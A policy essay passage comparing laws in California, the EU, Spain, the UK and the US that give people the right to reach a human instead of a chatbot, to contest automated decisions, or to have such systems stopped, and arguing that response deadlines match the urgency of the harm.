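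The unions also want to protect their members' jobs, and CWA later presented the bills Newsom signed as a defence against replacement by AI. That gives them a reason to exaggerate how bad chatbots are, but others share their complaint. In an Ipsos survey that the Assembly committee cites, 85 percent of respondents said they usually need a human to solve their problem. Chatbots have probably improved since then, so the figure might be lower in a newer survey.

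Business groups objected to the time limits on several grounds. A coalition led by CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, argued in April that agents who have to hurry make more mistakes. It described a caller who claims to be the executor of a dead customer's estate and wants to transfer a pension. Checking that claim takes time, and a rushed agent might give the money to a fraudster. This is a good argument against the original ten-minute cap on total hold time, but a weaker one against the final law, which limits how long the customer waits, not how long the agent talks to her.

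In its June letter, CalChamber objected that uniform deadlines make it harder to put urgent calls first, and that companies might have to staff for peak demand all the time. It asked for 48 hours. The appointment option addresses much of this objection, because a company can take urgent calls immediately and book the rest for the next day. But the act doesn't require companies to take urgent calls first.

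Suppose 100 customers call at once, ten of them urgently. Ten agents take six minutes per call, so they can start 30 calls within 15 minutes, and the company offers the other 70 customers an appointment the next day. If agents take the calls in a random order, about three of the urgent callers get help promptly and seven wait until the next day. If agents take urgent calls first, all ten get help immediately. Both approaches use the same staff and comply with the law.

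CalChamber also asked whether any live person would satisfy the 15-minute rule, or only someone able to solve the problem. The enacted definition covers anyone who provides customer service or technical support for the business, whether or not they have the authority to fix anything. A company could comply by having someone pick up the phone, take a message and put the customer back on hold. California's 30-second rule for calls about robotaxis has the same weakness.

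The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, made the most practical objection in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026). It pointed out that the bill didn't require companies to record their response times, so prosecutors would have to build a case from customers' complaints. The final act doesn't require records either. The foundation proposed judging companies instead by whether customers get their problems resolved, by a person or a machine. That would deal with the agent who only takes messages, but it would require even more record-keeping, and someone would have to decide what counts as resolved. If the standard had no deadline, a company could also meet it while resolving every problem too late.

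### Europe's right to a human

In July 2026, Irish news outlets reported a new right to speak to a human instead of a chatbot. The right covers only financial products and services, as the Irish Examiner's *You now have a new legal right to speak to a human* correctly reported. Two other reports made it sound much broader. Wilson (2026), in *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*, described it as a right for "shoppers", and the Meath Chronicle's *New law gives consumers right to speak to human instead of chatbot* (2026) applied it to buying "a product or service over the phone".

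Directive (EU) 2023/2673, on financial contracts made at a distance, gives consumers who are using a firm's online tools the right to human intervention before they sign a contract (Council of the EU, 2023). After they sign, they have this right only "in justified cases". The directive's introduction suggests that these could include major difficulties for the consumer, or a need for further explanation of the terms. Member states had to apply the directive from 19 June 2026, and Ireland's regulations followed on 30 June, according to Matheson's *Ireland’s new distance financial services rules* (2026).

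Its main purpose is to help people understand what they are buying. Someone who wants a person to check a chatbot's explanation of a loan has a clear right to ask, free of charge and during business hours. If a bank's software freezes a customer's account, she would have to argue that hers is a justified case. Neither customer is guaranteed a response within a set number of minutes or hours. For other purchases, EU consumers had no general right to deal with a human instead of a chatbot as of June 2025, according to LexisNexis' *EU consumer law and AI chatbots* (2025).

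Spain has gone further with its customer service law, Ley 10/2025, which applies to large companies and to providers of certain basic services. Companies have until 28 December 2026 to comply, according to KPMG (2026). Guidance from the business association CAEB (2026) advises companies to let customers move from an automated system to a person at any moment. Clifford Chance's *Píldoras legales sobre protección de consumidores (I)* (2026) explains that a customer who is unhappy with the agent can ask for a supervisor. This makes her more likely to reach someone with authority.

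The Spanish law also sets tighter limits than California's. Companies must answer at least 95 percent of calls in under three minutes on average, according to Kiwa's *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela*. They must resolve complaints within 15 working days, or within five for complaints about wrongful charges. Combining an average with a percentage leaves some room for long waits. If 95 callers wait two minutes and five wait an hour, the company still meets the standard. According to Clifford Chance, a call counts as answered once the customer can explain the problem and ask for personal attention, which may happen before she reaches anyone who can help.

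### Having a decision reviewed

Europe's best-known rule on reviewing automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. An organisation can make them if a contract requires it, a law permits it or the person has explicitly consented. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. A law that permits such decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

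Under the GDPR, an organisation must tell a person what it has done about their request within one month, and can take two more months if the request is complex. People who dispute the accuracy of their data can also have its use restricted while the organisation checks it. This could stop further decisions based on the same mistake, but it doesn't oblige anyone to restore a payment.

The right in Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so if a clerk approves each refusal, an organisation can argue that a person made the decision, even if the clerk spends only a minute on it. European regulators don't accept token human involvement, and in 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. The applicant still has to find out how much the clerk did, or how heavily the lender relied on the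 score.

The United Kingdom loosened its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. Organisations can now automate serious decisions on most legal grounds, although stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decisions and let them contest the result and obtain human intervention. The act treats a decision as automated if no person was meaningfully involved, which is a better test than whether someone clicked a button. The quality of organisations' reviews matters more now that they can automate more decisions.

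Two newer EU laws protect borrowers and people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Since 20 November 2026, the revised Consumer Credit Directive has required lenders to offer human review when they use automated processing to assess borrowers. The Platform Work Directive requires a person to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The company must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the company must reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights and the company can't correct it, the company must offer compensation. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules for app workers into national law.

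Two weeks is faster than the GDPR's month, but a courier may live on each week's earnings. One who earns €500 a week could lose €1,000 before the company has to reply. The directive relies on the first human decision to prevent that loss, which works only if the person deciding whether to close the account checks the evidence properly.

The Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain about the removal of an online post. Platforms must have qualified staff supervise decisions on these complaints and can't leave them entirely to software. They must handle complaints in a "timely" manner and reverse wrongful removals without undue delay, but the Act sets no fixed number of days. A candidate whose video is removed two days before an election needs an answer by the next morning, though a week's delay may not matter for an old holiday video.

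### Review in the United States

California's privacy agency has written rules on automated decisions about jobs, housing, credit, education and healthcare. The rules apply when technology replaces or largely replaces human judgement, and businesses already using such systems must comply from 1 January 2027. People can opt out, and the business then has up to 15 business days to stop using the technology on their data. A business doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to someone who can overturn the decision.

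The rules therefore let many businesses choose between an opt-out and a fallback, although an opt-out may not help someone an automated system has already wrongly rejected.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it before it took effect, and replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law lets people ask for human review of an adverse decision, to the extent that this is commercially reasonable. The original had an unusual exception that let a business refuse an appeal if the delay might endanger the person's life or safety. The exception makes sense if the appeal would hold up urgent treatment. But if the system has refused the treatment, a patient in danger is the one who most needs the appeal, and a faster deadline would protect her better than an exception.

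The Office of Management and Budget's memo M-25-21, from April 2025, covers federal agencies' own use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must give people affected by these decisions access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". The memo binds agencies, unlike the White House's earlier *Blueprint*, but it doesn't define "timely", and individuals generally can't sue to enforce it.

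### Having the system stopped

Reviewing cases one at a time does little to correct a system that keeps making the same mistake. Under M-25-21, agencies should also give high-impact AI an appropriate fail-safe, where practicable, to minimise the risk of significant harm. Agencies had a year to put the memo's safeguards in place. After that, they were supposed to stop using any system that did not comply, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver.

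Outsiders cannot easily tell how many agencies complied. Each agency assesses its own systems, and its public inventory can show that an appeal process exists, but not how long appeals take or how many succeed. Michigan's unemployment agency also had an appeal process, so the existence of one does not show that it works. An independent check would need the dates of each appeal and its answer, and a test of whether staff could actually switch the system off.

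The EU's AI Act will set stricter rules for stopping automated systems. Its human oversight rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that a person can ignore or reverse an output, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". This is close to a safe holding state, although the act leaves providers to work out what is safe for each system. Halting a benefits system by stopping all payments, for example, would not be safe for claimants with rent due.

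Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. They must also suspend a system if they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. But the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, people mostly have to rely on the GDPR and sector-specific laws.

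The organisation's staff and regulators have the right to stop a system, but a claimant doesn't. The act also doesn't give her a general right to human review. She can complain to a regulator, but an investigation could take months.

### Which deadlines fit the harm

The table compares the main rules. The last column shows whether each one provides interim relief.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Who enforces it | Is the harm suspended meanwhile? |
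|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 1609 | A customer asks for a person | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | Public prosecutors | No |
| EU directive on distance financial contracts | A consumer using online tools asks for a person | None | National authorities | No, but most users haven't signed yet |
| Spain's Ley 10/2025 | A customer calls or complains | Three minutes on average for calls, 15 working days for complaints, five for wrongful charges | Consumer authorities | Not in general |
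| GDPR, Article 22 | A person contests a decision made solely by machine | One month, or three if complex | Data protection authorities and courts | Only the use of disputed data |
| Platform Work Directive | A worker asks for a review | Two weeks | National authorities and courts | No |
| Digital Services Act | A user complains about a removal | "Timely" | National regulators and the European Commission | No |
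| M-25-21 | A person appeals against a federal agency's AI-based decision | "Timely" | The agencies themselves | Not required |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | An organisation has reason to think its system is dangerous | No fixed time to suspend it | National authorities | Yes, if stopping is safe |

A fixed time limit is easier to enforce than a requirement to be "timely", because customers can see when a company has missed it. But most of these limits have little to do with how soon harm will happen. AB 1609 sets the same 15-minute limit for a question about a sofa delivery as for a failed insulin pump. The law lets a company keep a customer waiting for up to an hour in total, which could be too long if the pump is delivering too much insulin, even though the sofa customer could easily wait until the next day.

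A few rules adjust the deadline to the harm that delay can do. California has a one-hour limit for pharmacies because a patient may need medicine the same day, and Spain's shorter deadline for wrongful charges gets money back to people sooner. The AI Act will require companies to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within ten after a death and two after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Those reports go to regulators after the damage has happened, so they may protect other people later but do little for the person already harmed.

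A better way to set a limit is to work backward from when harm would occur. If harm will occur 60 minutes after a failure, and a person needs ten minutes to understand the problem and 20 to fix it, someone has to answer within 30 minutes of the failure. Those 30 minutes include any time the customer takes to notice it. A regulator can't calculate this for every call, but it could set a few tiers. Threats to life or safety might need an answer within a minute or two, problems with money for food or rent the same day, and everything else within a few days. This would let companies spend less on trivial requests than a uniform limit does.

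People may exaggerate how urgent their cases are, and if everyone does, reviewers can't tell which to handle first. American health insurance has a workable solution. Medicare Advantage insurers normally have 30 days to decide an appeal over care that a patient hasn't yet received, but only 72 hours if waiting could seriously endanger the patient's life, health or recovery. If the patient's doctor supports the request on those grounds, the insurer must treat it as urgent. An eviction notice could likewise show urgency for someone whose benefits have stopped, although a person in danger should be able to speak to someone without first producing a document.

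Even 72 hours can be too long, and Medicare has a separate rule for patients who think a hospital is discharging them too soon. A patient can appeal to an outside reviewer until midnight on the day of discharge. The reviewer normally decides within a day of receiving the records. The patient can stay in the hospital until noon on the day after the decision, even if the decision is late, and pays only her usual share of the costs for the extra days.
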